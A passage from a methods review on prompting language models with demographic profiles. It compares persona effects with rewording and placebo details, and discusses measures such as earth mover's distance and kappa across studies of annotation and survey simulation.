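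Estimating the effect of demographics requires comparing the last test with the earlier ones. In the last test, 18% of the answers changed when demographics were added, but 16% changed with an irrelevant detail and about 12% changed by chance alone. On this count, demographics account for at most about two of the 18 percentage points. Even those two are uncertain, because the margin of error on the difference is roughly ten points in either direction.

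Subtracting the counts gives only a rough answer, because the effects of different edits do not simply add up. If the rerun rate is 12% under all three prompts, the formula above implies that the house number edit typically shifts the probability of "yes" by 20 percentage points and the new profile shifts it by 24. Both shifts are considerable, and the demographic one is only slightly larger.

The direction of the changes could still alter the conclusion. Suppose 15 of the 18 changes went from "no" to "yes" and three went the other way, while the 16 changes caused by the house number split evenly. Chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as the first less than 1% of the time. The new profile would then have a real effect, even though it caused only two more changes than the house number. If the 18 changes had split 9 to 9, they would show no consistent effect in either direction.

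### Adding a profile compared with rewording the prompt

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of a profile with the effect of wording in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*. They tested 17 instruction-tuned models from six families on 1,000 texts from each of seven datasets. The models labeled how toxic or hateful a text was, what position it took or how positive it sounded. People often disagree about such labels, partly along demographic lines.

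The profiles gave a person's gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. For each text, Beck and colleagues compared the model's most common label across five profiles with the label it gave without a profile. They also tried each kind of detail on its own. For two of the models, they kept the profile and changed the instruction. In one version they asked how a person with these characteristics would rate the text, another began with "Imagine you are a person of", and a minimal version contained only the details and the text.

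The table shows how many labels changed for InstructGPT, the largest model in the study. The first column of figures uses the full profile or the single detail, whichever changed the most labels.

| Task and dataset | Adding details | Rewording, no profile | Rewording, same profile | Minimal version, same profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, forum comments | 17% | 19% | 10% | 40% |
| Toxicity, news comments | 8% | 5% | 4% | 13% |
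| Hate speech, Gab | 6% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Hate speech, Twitter | 8% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Stance, Twitter | 10% | 10% | 8% | 17% |
| Stance, news on global warming | 17% | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 37% | 16% | 14% | 36% |

In five of the seven datasets, adding details changed clearly more labels than rewording a prompt without them. This is some evidence that the details themselves mattered, although picking the most influential details favours this result. But in every dataset, the minimal version changed about as many labels as adding the details, or more. Other models were far less stable. Adding a profile changed 84% of the toxicity labels that Dolly-V2 (2.8 billion parameters) gave to forum comments, and 90% of its sentiment labels.

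These figures measure the effect of including a profile, not the effect of describing the person as a woman rather than a man. When Beck and colleagues changed only the stated gender, the mix of toxicity labels barely changed, while changing the model made a much larger difference. There was also no text for which the profiles changed the label in all 17 models.

Beck and colleagues found no significant correlation between the share of labels that changed when a demographic profile was added and the improvement in accuracy. In two datasets, they gave a model the real profile of the person who had labelled a text and tested whether it predicted that person's label. The profile raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment.

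Adding a profile also makes the prompt longer, and Beck and colleagues did not test irrelevant details of similar length. It is therefore unclear from their results how much of the effect comes from the demographic information and how much from the extra text.

### Countries, foods, planets and house numbers

*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing comparison, an equivalent of the placebo group in a drug trial, whose patients receive a pill with no active ingredient. A study that compares a model's answers for a person from Japan with those for a person from Morocco is like a trial that compares two drugs without a placebo group.

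Mukherjee and colleagues used nine kinds of detail. Four had a clear link to a region: country, personal name, favourite food and the word for a relative. The other five served as placebos: an illness, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number. Each kind had 30 versions, such as 30 countries or 30 house numbers, and each version appeared in five wordings. Combining these with 50 questions from each of four datasets gave 270,000 answers per model. Answers should vary with a person's background on EtiCor, which covers regional etiquette, and CALI, which covers inferences that depend on culture. They should vary much less on the science and economics questions taken from MMLU and on ETHICS, which covers common-sense morality.

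To measure variation on a question, they counted how many of the five wordings led to each answer option under each version of a detail, then calculated the variance of these counts across the 30 versions. Random variation between runs would raise this variance for the placebos and the cultural details alike, so comparing the two doesn't require a separate rerun test.

If a model uses the details sensibly, its answers should vary most when cultural details precede questions about culture, and hardly at all otherwise. Only GPT-4 of the four models came close to this pattern. The answers of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural details. On the science and economics questions, mentioning an illness changed Llama's answers more than any other kind of detail.

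Related details also had different effects. Compared with no detail, mentioning India changed 7 of Llama's 50 answers on MMLU, and mentioning biryani changed 14. If the model had responded to Indian culture in both cases, the two effects should have been similar. Mukherjee and colleagues also correlated accuracy across the 30 countries for pairs of cultural details, and most correlations were below 0.15.

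Llama's written reasoning suggests that it went wrong partly because irrelevant details changed how it interpreted the question. One ETHICS question was about someone who admired a neighbour's prized roses and picked them. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama checked the sentence's grammar and called it acceptable. When the language was Java, Llama judged whether the act was moral and answered "unacceptable".

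Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that illnesses and hobbies vary somewhat by region, which makes them imperfect placebos. House numbers and planets avoid that problem. GPT-4 also varied on ETHICS, but some of those questions were dilemmas on which cultures might reasonably differ. The models tested are now old, and GPT-4's better result shows that the placebo effect differs between models, so a current model needs its own test.

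### Later tests with matched comparisons

Later studies have confirmed that irrelevant changes to a prompt can change answers as much as demographic ones do. They have also shown that a real demographic effect can be hard to detect from the flip rate.

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude rated texts when given demographic details, placebo details or no details. Some placebo details changed the ratings more than some demographic ones did. But the placebo changes followed no clear pattern, while the demographic changes were more systematic. Comparing only the total amount of change would not have revealed this difference.

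*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison between changing demographic details and rewording. The details mostly describe a patient in a medical case rather than a survey respondent, but the same method works for both. Changing the patient's gender in 919 cases changed the model's answer in 14.9% of them, while rewording a single sentence changed it in 14.1%.

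Yang and colleagues also found that larger edits changed more answers. When they reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of cases, 6% of the answers to one question changed. When they reworded 60%, 14% changed. They therefore matched each rewording to the demographic edit by the share of tokens changed. Otherwise, the effect of a one-word change of gender could seem small compared with that of a complete rewrite.

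They applied the method to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models' medical decisions. Two Llama models answered three questions about 100 cases. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed an edit having a significantly larger effect than rewording. All five were tests of colourful language in the smaller model, not of gender.

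Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than reruns of the same prompt. But 12 of those 14 showed no more change than rewording the prompt produced, so a comparison with reruns alone would have been misleading.

The method can detect an effect when there is one. With the question "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's. The method also detected a gender bias in Qwen3-32B when the model classified short biographies as describing professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. But the model assigned nearly all the probability to one answer for most biographies, so the flip rate barely reflected this bias. The gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points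 more answers than rewording did.

The negative results call for some caution because a hundred cases may be too few to reveal a modest effect, and rewording a medical case can change its meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore describe the gender effects as indistinguishable from those of rewording, without claiming that they are zero.

Some statistical measures of size can instead exaggerate an effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, changes one field of a profile at a time and measures the resulting shift in answers in two ways. One divides the average shift by how much the shift varies between respondents, so a tiny shift can look large if it is nearly the same for everyone. The other divides the shift by the spread of real people's answers, so it can be compared directly with the difference between human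 groups.

Even a change that exceeds every placebo may not be due to the attribute the researcher edited. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) shows that changing one trait in a profile can also shift choices that reflect traits the profile doesn't mention. A model told that a respondent is 70 may also answer as if that person were more religious. That could be right in a simulated survey, since age and religion are related among real people, but it would be a mistake in an experiment meant to isolate the effect of age.

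### Which wordings reduce stereotypes and improve agreement

If wording matters this much, some ways of giving a model a profile may work better than others. Lutz and colleagues tested this with the formats they found in 47 earlier papers. They combined three ways of assigning the role with three ways of signalling the group to make nine types of prompt.

| | Options |
|---|---|
| Assigning the role | Direct instruction ("You are…"), third person ("Think of…"), or a scripted interview |
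| Signalling the group | A plain description ("a Hispanic woman"), a labelled category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez") |

Each type had two phrasings, so that the result would not depend on one choice of words. The five open models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 3 27B. The 15 groups combined five racial or ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and white) with three genders (women, men and nonbinary people). Each model wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies as a member of each group. It also answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, but only for eight of the groups, because the human data did not cover nonbinary or Middle Eastern respondents.

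Lutz and colleagues measured stereotyping partly by counting "marked words", which appear significantly more often in texts for one group than in texts for white people or men. Examples included "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-white groups. Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions from all five models. Both also tended to produce more varied texts within each group.

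In a regression for Llama 3.3 70B, the number of marked words in self-descriptions had a predicted standard deviation across groups of 14.3 when the prompt used a direct instruction and a plain description, and 3.1 when it used an interview and a name. Neither switching from "You are" to "Think of" nor using the other phrasing of the same format made a significant difference. Because the models' answers changed little with some rewordings and a lot with others, a study that tries only near-synonyms may wrongly conclude that its results are robust.

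Format also affected the language of the answers. When OLMo 2 32B received an English prompt to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were not in English. The interview format reduced that share to zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the interview format raised the share from 8.3% under a direct instruction to 12.6%.

For the survey questions, Lutz and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and those of the real group, which is how far the model's answers would have to move along the answer scale, on average, to match people's. OLMo 2 7B came closest to the human answers. With a plain description or a labelled category, its average distance was 0.14 under a direct instruction and 0.12 in an interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With names, the average was 0.14 in all three formats, so for this model the improvement came from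 the interview and not from the names.

Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they give the model less information. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France, including a history enthusiast from Paris. A model that doesn't recognize the group from the name will produce fewer stereotypes about it, but it will also miss real differences of opinion. Fewer marked words therefore do not prove that a simulation is more accurate.

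The two models that did worst on the survey, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did poorly with every format. On average, their answers were further from the human answers than random answers were. Llama 3.3 70B was good at identifying the majority's choice, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 99.9%. This is the overconfidence described earlier, and introducing the profile in a better way does not remove it.

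The study covered only race and gender, in English, and did not vary the order of the answer options. Its results support starting with the interview for similar models and tasks, but a researcher who uses a newer model, or adds age and party to the profile, would have to repeat the comparison.

### What a study with one wording can show

Many studies use a single prompt template and change only the profile. The identical wording might seem to cancel out when the researcher compares two groups, but it cancels only if it affects both groups equally. Let $y_{gw}$ be the share of "yes" answers for group $g$ under wording $w$:

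$$y_{gw} = \mu + \alpha_g + \beta_w + \gamma_{gw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_g$ is the effect of the group, $\beta_w$ is the effect of the wording on everyone, and $\gamma_{gw}$ is the extra effect that the wording has on that particular group. The difference between groups $g$ and $h$ under one wording is

$$y_{gw} - y_{hw} = (\alpha_g - \alpha_h) + (\gamma_{gw} - \gamma_{hw})$$

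The shared effect $\beta_w$ cancels, but the $\gamma$ terms remain. With only one wording, no number of reruns can separate the $\gamma$ terms from the difference between the groups.

In another invented example, a model shows a gap of 10 points between women and men under the first wording. Four other wordings give gaps of 2, −3, 6 and 5 points. The average across all five is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the true average gap could be zero. Researchers who tested only the first wording could have run the prompt thousands of times and reported the 10-point gap with great confidence.

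A study with one wording can still show what a model does with that prompt. This is enough to disprove a general claim, such as the claim that a model never changes its advice when the asker's race changes. It may also be enough for a company whose product will use exactly that prompt, as long as the company compares the answers with human data and repeats the check when the model changes.

A test that uses only one prompt template cannot show that a difference in answers reflects how the model represents a group in general. It also cannot show that one model represents a group better than another, because the ranking might change with the template. An unchanged answer does not show that the profile has no effect, because an effect might appear with a different format.

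Researchers handle this limitation in different ways. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives 31 details about each respondent in a fixed order and warns that its results may partly reflect this design. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reran all 23 of its models with an interview-style prompt. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) goes further and estimates the sources of variation separately for each model and question. It runs one prompt ten times to measure variation due to chance, and uses 30 wordings at a temperature of zero to measure variation due to phrasing. If a model mostly refuses to answer, the study records its variation across reruns as undefined instead of zero, because otherwise a model that always refused would look perfectly stable.

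## Whether the answer moves towards the group named

A profile can change a model's answers more than any placebo does and still move the answers further from what the people it describes would say. Checking for this requires answers from real members of the group and some idea of how much people's answers depend on their demographic details.

### How much demographics explain about people's answers

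Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this for ten sets of ratings in which several people judged each text. They fitted a regression that splits each rating into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = \beta x_j + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $j$'s rating of text $i$, $\beta x_j$ is the part predicted by details about the person, $u_i$ is the part due to the text, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. For comparison, they ran a similar regression on people's votes in the 2012 American National Election Studies. The table gives the share of the variance that each part explains.

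| What people judged or did | Details about the person | Explained by the details | Explained by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 44% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 29% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics and attitudes | 3.6% | 29% |
| Irony in online replies | Demographics | 9.1% | 20% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Demographics, attitudes and habits | 10.6% | 24% |
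| Presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes and behaviour | 71.9% | – |

The personal details explained no more than 10.6% of the variance in any of the ten sets. The 71.9% for the vote comes from a regression that included people's attitudes and behaviour, so it is not the share that age, sex and race explain. Hu and Collier point out that a linear regression ignores combinations of details, such as an effect of age that exists only among women, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

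A difference between groups can matter to a pollster even if it explains only a small share of the variance in answers. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, half of all respondents say yes, and the shares saying yes in the two groups differ by $g$. Group membership then explains $g^2$ of the variance. If 55% of women and 45% of men say yes, sex explains 1% of the variance. A gap of 32 points explains about 10%, and explaining 72% would take a gap of about 85 points.

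If a demographic detail explains only 1% of the variation in people's answers, it should explain about 1% of the variation in a model's answers, and nearly all the variation should occur among runs with the same profile. If the model instead answers "yes" for every woman and "no" for every man, gender explains 100% of the variation. When a demographic detail changes most of a model's answers, the model is most likely overreacting to it, unless human data show an equally large divide.

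In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could find patterns that a linear regression would miss. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using 147,297 ratings that 2,614 people in the United States gave to 21,632 texts. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographic details (gender, age, race and education), an ID number for the rater, or both.

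The demographic details improved predictions for new texts rated by people in the training data, but the ID number improved them far more. Adding the details to the ID number made no substantial difference. Neither noticeably improved predictions for people who were not in the training data. An ID number can't help with someone new, but age and race should help if the model has learned how they relate to ratings.

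Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier improvement to rare profiles. The offensiveness data had 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Asian man in his fifties with a graduate degree. The model could learn that man's rating habits by using his profile like an ID number. The gains were largest for raters with a unique profile, and raters whose profile many others shared showed no consistent gains.

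This result is limited because just over a hundred people rated safety, which is a small number for learning about groups. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite a study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics helped and ID numbers did not. Still, if training on real ratings helps a model so little with people whose ratings it wasn't trained on, a prompt alone is unlikely to do much better. When Orlikowski and colleagues put the demographic details in the prompt of the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B, accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. It clearly improved only on politeness, by about three points on a scale of 100. The 70B version improved slightly on three tasks and got worse on two.

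### Predicting individual answers from a profile

Hu and Collier also tested six large models, including GPT-4, with and without profiles on four of their datasets. On one toxicity dataset, GPT-4's predictions explained 56% of the variance in people's ratings without profiles and 53% with them. The share fell from 16% to 12% on the other toxicity dataset, rose from 3% to 5% on irony, and hardly changed on politeness. Averaged over the six models, the change on each dataset ranged from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six. Most of that gain came from one base model, Llama 2 70B, which had done badly without profiles.

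Profiles helped most with texts on which people often disagreed but only slightly, such as one rated 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, because a small change is enough to correct a prediction there. They helped less when ratings ran from one end of the scale to the other, because the model would have had to change its initial prediction completely.

Hu and Collier used the election survey to see what happens when personal details matter more. They chose 21 questions, on subjects from same-sex marriage to how often people pray, and gave models a shorter and a longer profile of each of 600 respondents. For each question, they used a linear regression to measure how much of the variation in the answers those details could explain. One of the best 70B models explained 81% as much variation as the regression did. But when the regression explained less than 10%, the models' predictions often explained almost nothing.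 The models could therefore use a profile when it was closely related to the answer, but in most of the rating datasets it was not.

However, the share of variance explained doesn't show whether a model has come closer to a group. Computing it involves fitting a line that can stretch or shrink the predictions, so a model that doubles every difference between people scores as well as one that gets every difference exactly right. To find out whether the model has come closer, researchers have to compare its answers directly with the group's.

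### Earth mover's distance and the gain from a profile

Daniela Occhipinti, Andrea Piergentili and Marco Guerini do this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* using the earth mover's distance (EMD), another name for the Wasserstein distance that Lutz and colleagues used. EMD measures how much of one distribution must move along the answer scale, and how far, to match the other. On a scale of five options, if everyone in one group picks the lowest option and everyone in the other picks the next one up, the EMD is 1. If everyone in the second group picks the highest option instead, it is 4. Total variation distance would be 1 in both cases, because it ignores how far apart the options are.

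With $K$ options, model probabilities $p_j$ and human shares $q_j$, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the two running totals:

$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{j\le k}p_j - \sum_{j\le k}q_j\right|$$

The largest possible distance is $K-1$, so dividing by it and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

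The gain from a profile, $\Delta s$, is the similarity to a group when the model has that group's profile, $p^{(g)}$, minus the similarity to the same group when it has none, $p_{\emptyset}$:

$$\Delta s = s(p^{(g)},q^{(g)}) - s(p_{\emptyset},q^{(g)})$$

On a five-point scale, a $\Delta s$ of +0.01 means the answers are on average 0.04 of a step closer to the group's.

Occhipinti and colleagues illustrate the method with a Reddit comment about old men who make laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated it from A, "not offensive at all", to E, "very offensive". Llama 70B then rated it with no profile, as a man, and as a woman. The last column shows the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

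| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Llama, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| Llama as a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Llama as a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |

The men and women had the same average rating, but the two profiles gave averages of 0.36 and 0.05. Judged by averages, the female profile made Llama's rating less accurate for the women, moving it from 0.24 too high to 0.33 too low. Yet $\Delta s$ is positive for both profiles.

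For the women, the running totals after A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 and 0.75. With the female profile, Llama's are 0.84, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00. The gaps add up to 1.30, so $s$ is 0.675. Without a profile, they add up to 1.45 and $s$ is 0.638, so the profile raises $s$ by about 0.04. The model overshot the women's average, but half of the women had chosen A, so moving most of the probability there brought the model slightly closer to their overall distribution of answers. For the men, the sum of the gaps fell from 0.97 to 0.35, which raised $s$ by 0.155.

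A positive $\Delta s$ therefore doesn't show that a model can predict how a group differs from others. In this example, the answer given with the male profile has a similarity of 0.80 to the women's ratings, compared with 0.675 for the female profile. Both profiles raised the similarity mainly because Llama had initially rated the comment too offensive, so almost any decrease in its rating would have helped.

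The numbers also come from only four raters per group. If the woman who chose E had chosen A, the gain for women would have been +0.41. If one of the women who chose A had chosen E, the gain would have been −0.34. One comment with so few raters can illustrate the formula, but conclusions about men and women need averages over many texts.

### Whom the profiles helped in 23 open models

Occhipinti and colleagues took those averages over 7,210 texts from Orlikowski and colleagues' collection, which 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each profile gave one or two details about gender, age, race or education, and the researchers read the model's probabilities for the five options directly.

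Even with no profile, the models' ratings were closer to those of White people than to those of Black people, with an average gap in $s$ of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. Across the three tasks together, every model was closest to people with a college degree. The models were almost equally close to men and women. The pattern was weaker on offensiveness alone, where three of the 12 tuned models were not closer to White than to Black raters, and nine were closest to people with at most a high-school education. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* had also found two proprietary models furthest from Black raters and no closer to one gender than the other.

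The sizes of these gaps may be misleading because the score favours groups with more raters. A prediction can entirely miss one person's rating, but many people's ratings spread over the scale, so almost any prediction overlaps with some of them. The score also favours predictions that are spread across the options. If Llama had given each option 20% in the example above, its similarity to the women's ratings would have been 0.85, higher than with either profile.

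To check for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text, and counted how often the model's most likely option was also the group's most common one. The racial gap remained in both checks for every tuned model. In the base models, much of the gap disappeared, so it had come largely from the number of raters.

Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average, or about one-twentieth of a step on the rating scale. Among the 12 tuned models, the match improved for five, worsened for five and stayed the same for two. Larger models matched people better overall, but adding a profile helped them no more than it helped smaller models.

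The average for tuned models combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Similarity rose slightly for White people, men, and people with a college degree or at most a high-school education. It fell for women, Asian people, people with a graduate degree, and Black people, who had the largest drop ($\Delta s$ = −0.033). The losses were largest on offensiveness, at −0.035 for women, −0.074 for Black people and −0.087 for Black women. Similarity did not fall for any minority group on politeness.

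Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as a move towards majority groups and away from minority groups. That description fits race well but the other categories less well, since women are not a minority of the population and people with graduate degrees are not usually considered disadvantaged.

Changing the prompt format did not remove the losses. Lutz and colleagues found that stereotypes were reduced when the model stated its own demographic details in a scripted interview. With this format, the effect became negative for all 16 groups in tuned models and stayed positive for all 16 in base models.

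### Why a correct adjustment can count as a loss

The data don't show whether tuned models misrepresent how Black people judge offensiveness, because $\Delta s$ also depends on the model's ratings before the profile is added. Suppose those ratings are $b$ higher than the average person's, a group's true ratings are $\delta$ higher, and $b$ is larger than $\delta$. Before the profile, the model's average is too high for this group by $b - \delta$. If the profile raises the rating by exactly $\delta$, the model has reproduced the group difference perfectly, but its average is now too high by $b$. Because the error has grown, $\Delta s$ will usually be negative.

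Something like this seems to have happened with Black raters. On the scale from 0 to 1, they rated comments 0.052 more offensive than people in general did. Their profile raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080, which is the right direction but about 50% too far. When a profile raised the tuned models' ratings, those ratings tended to move away from human ones, which suggests that they were too high to begin with. If so, even an increase of exactly 0.052 could have reduced similarity by about 0.05. Exaggeration may therefore explain only part of the 0.074 drop in similarity.

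Women's ratings differed from the overall average by only 0.003, but the female profile raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.039. The profile introduced a difference that is almost absent from the human ratings.

For politeness, the starting point had the opposite effect. Without a profile, the models' average rating was 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people, so nearly any increase improved the match. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than others did, but the Asian profile raised the models' ratings. Only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction in which the group actually differed.

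Comparing two profiles with each other largely removes the effect of the starting point. The table makes this comparison using the average shifts that Occhipinti and colleagues report. The figures are approximate because the groups did not all rate the same texts.

| Difference in average rating | People | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
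| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

On offensiveness, the base models came close to the real difference between Black and White raters, while the tuned models overstated it by half. On intimacy, the tuned models came closer than the base models. On politeness, both kinds got the direction of the difference wrong. These models do not reliably reproduce the differences between the groups, but they do not always exaggerate them either.

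Occhipinti and colleagues call instruction tuning a possible source of the uneven effect, since the effect appears in a model's tuned version but not its base version. The matched pairs are good evidence that tuning changes how a model responds to a profile. But the base models' gains do not show that they understand the groups better. Base models rated offensiveness too high, and the profiles lowered those ratings for White people, Asian people, men and women. Without a profile, base models also scored 0.077 lower than tuned ones, so they had more room to improve.

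### Every combination of attributes

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether more details give a model a better picture of the person. It tried every possible combination of the attributes in five datasets. With eight attributes, that makes 255 combinations. It used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt.

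Except on emotions, they measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version they used treats a near miss as a smaller error than a large one:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often the person chose $i$ and the model chose $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that pair would occur by chance. Emotions have no natural order, so the measure for them was plain accuracy.

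| Task | Attributes | Models that did best without a profile | Example of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 8 | 1 of 5 | Qwen2.5 7B, 0.157 to 0.294, with age, LGBTQ status and importance of religion |
| Sentiment | 9 | 2 of 5 | Modest gains only |
| Politeness | 5 | 4 of 5 | Gemma 3 12B, with any single attribute |
| Offensiveness | 5 | 3 of 5 | Qwen2.5 7B, 0.205 to 0.256, with race |
| Emotion | 7 | 2 of 5 | Mistral 7B, 12.9 percentage points, with age |

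In 12 of the 25 combinations of model and task that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested, agreement was highest with no demographic attributes. Among the models that did benefit from attributes, one needed five for sentiment and another needed four or five for emotion. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that agreement is highest with one to three attributes and that the full set never helps. Adding an attribute could also lower agreement considerably, as when race reduced DeepSeek-R1 7B's kappa on politeness from 0.244 to 0.101.

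The comparison between profiles of different lengths is also biased against the full set, because it uses the best result for each number of attributes. With eight attributes, there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to choose all eight, and the best of 56 noisy results will tend to look better than a single one. This bias cannot explain all of the decline, since the full set was significantly worse on toxicity for most models. Because of it, though, a researcher who picks the best combination should check it on new data.

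Choosing good attributes in advance was difficult. None of the 25 correlations between how well an attribute predicted differences in people's ratings and how much it improved the models' agreement was significant. Kamruzzaman and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on words combined with demographic details, to see how much could be learned from each attribute. The attributes it learned more from tended to help the language models a little more on sentiment, but helped four of the five models less on offensiveness.

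They explain this by what they call directional coherence, the extent to which subgroups of an attribute agree on which words matter. For toxicity, racial groups gave similar weight to the same words (an average correlation of 0.25), and race was among the attributes that helped. For sentiment, the correlation between men and women was −0.63, and prompts that gave a gender mostly failed. They argue that a prompt cannot satisfy subgroups that weight words in opposite ways.

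That argument is hard to accept as it stands. A prompt names one subgroup at a time, so a profile should help most where subgroups differ, such as when men and women respond to words in opposite ways, and add little where they agree. The pattern makes more sense if these small models can't reproduce real differences between subgroups and their gains come from a general shift in their ratings, as on politeness in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. The offensiveness results do not fit the explanation well either, since race helped there although its subgroups agreed less than those of age, which often did harm. With only five attributes for that task, the correlations are fragile in any case.

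Kamruzzaman and colleagues also measured how a profile changes activity inside the models. A language model contains small units, called neurons, that become more or less active as it processes text. For each answer, the researchers listed the ten most active neurons in each layer and calculated what share of them appeared only when the prompt had a profile. On toxicity, Llama's and Qwen's answers agreed better with people's on the attributes that activated more of these new neurons (correlations of about 0.75). On emotion, Gemma showed the opposite pattern (a correlation of −0.98). DeepSeek had the largest share of new neurons, yet a profile seldom improved its answers. A profile can therefore cause a large change inside a model, as it can in its answers, without bringing the model closer to the group.

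### Answers to the World Values Survey

Surveys differ from text-rating tasks in that they ask everyone the same questions about their own views. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) used 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and attitudes. The researchers gave two open models up to eight details about each of more than 2,300 respondents and counted how often each model chose the same answer as that person.

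| | No profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of answers. Neither model's overall change was statistically significant, including on a second measure that gave partial credit for near misses. Most questions were barely affected, and a few accounted for the largest changes in both directions.

The paper's detailed results are milder than its abstract, which says that profiles often make answers significantly worse and can harm underrepresented groups. With Qwen3 4B, exact matches rose from 35.2% to 36.8% for Black respondents and from 40.3% to 40.7% for White ones. Both models also did slightly better for people with low incomes and for the unemployed, two groups they had matched less well than average. Few of the subgroup differences were significant, and some of the groups were tiny, such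 as the four farm owners. These results don't confirm or rule out the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found for minority groups, since the task, the models and the measure were all different.

Counting exact matches also undervalues realistic variety. Suppose 60% of a group says yes. A model that always says yes for this group matches 60% of its members, while one that says yes in a random 60% of cases matches only 52% ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), even though it reproduces the group's distribution. A profile could therefore make a simulated sample more realistic while lowering this score.

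### The same question for leading models

The models in these 2026 studies are all open, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. $\Delta s$ showed no link to model size, which suggests that a somewhat larger model of the same kind would not do better. But this is little evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hu and Collier's comparison included GPT-4, but in the June 2023 version.

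Later work on proprietary models mostly doesn't test whether naming a group moves the answer towards that group. For example, Hu and colleagues included 6,343 cases in SimBench that measure how closely a model can predict one demographic group's answers to a survey question. They chose questions on which groups differ. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, had the most trouble with groups defined by religion or ideology.

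Measuring that requires a second run without the profile. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses such a baseline for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to isolate what information about the respondent adds. Calculating $\Delta s$ for each demographic group would require enough human answers from every group, but no further model runs.

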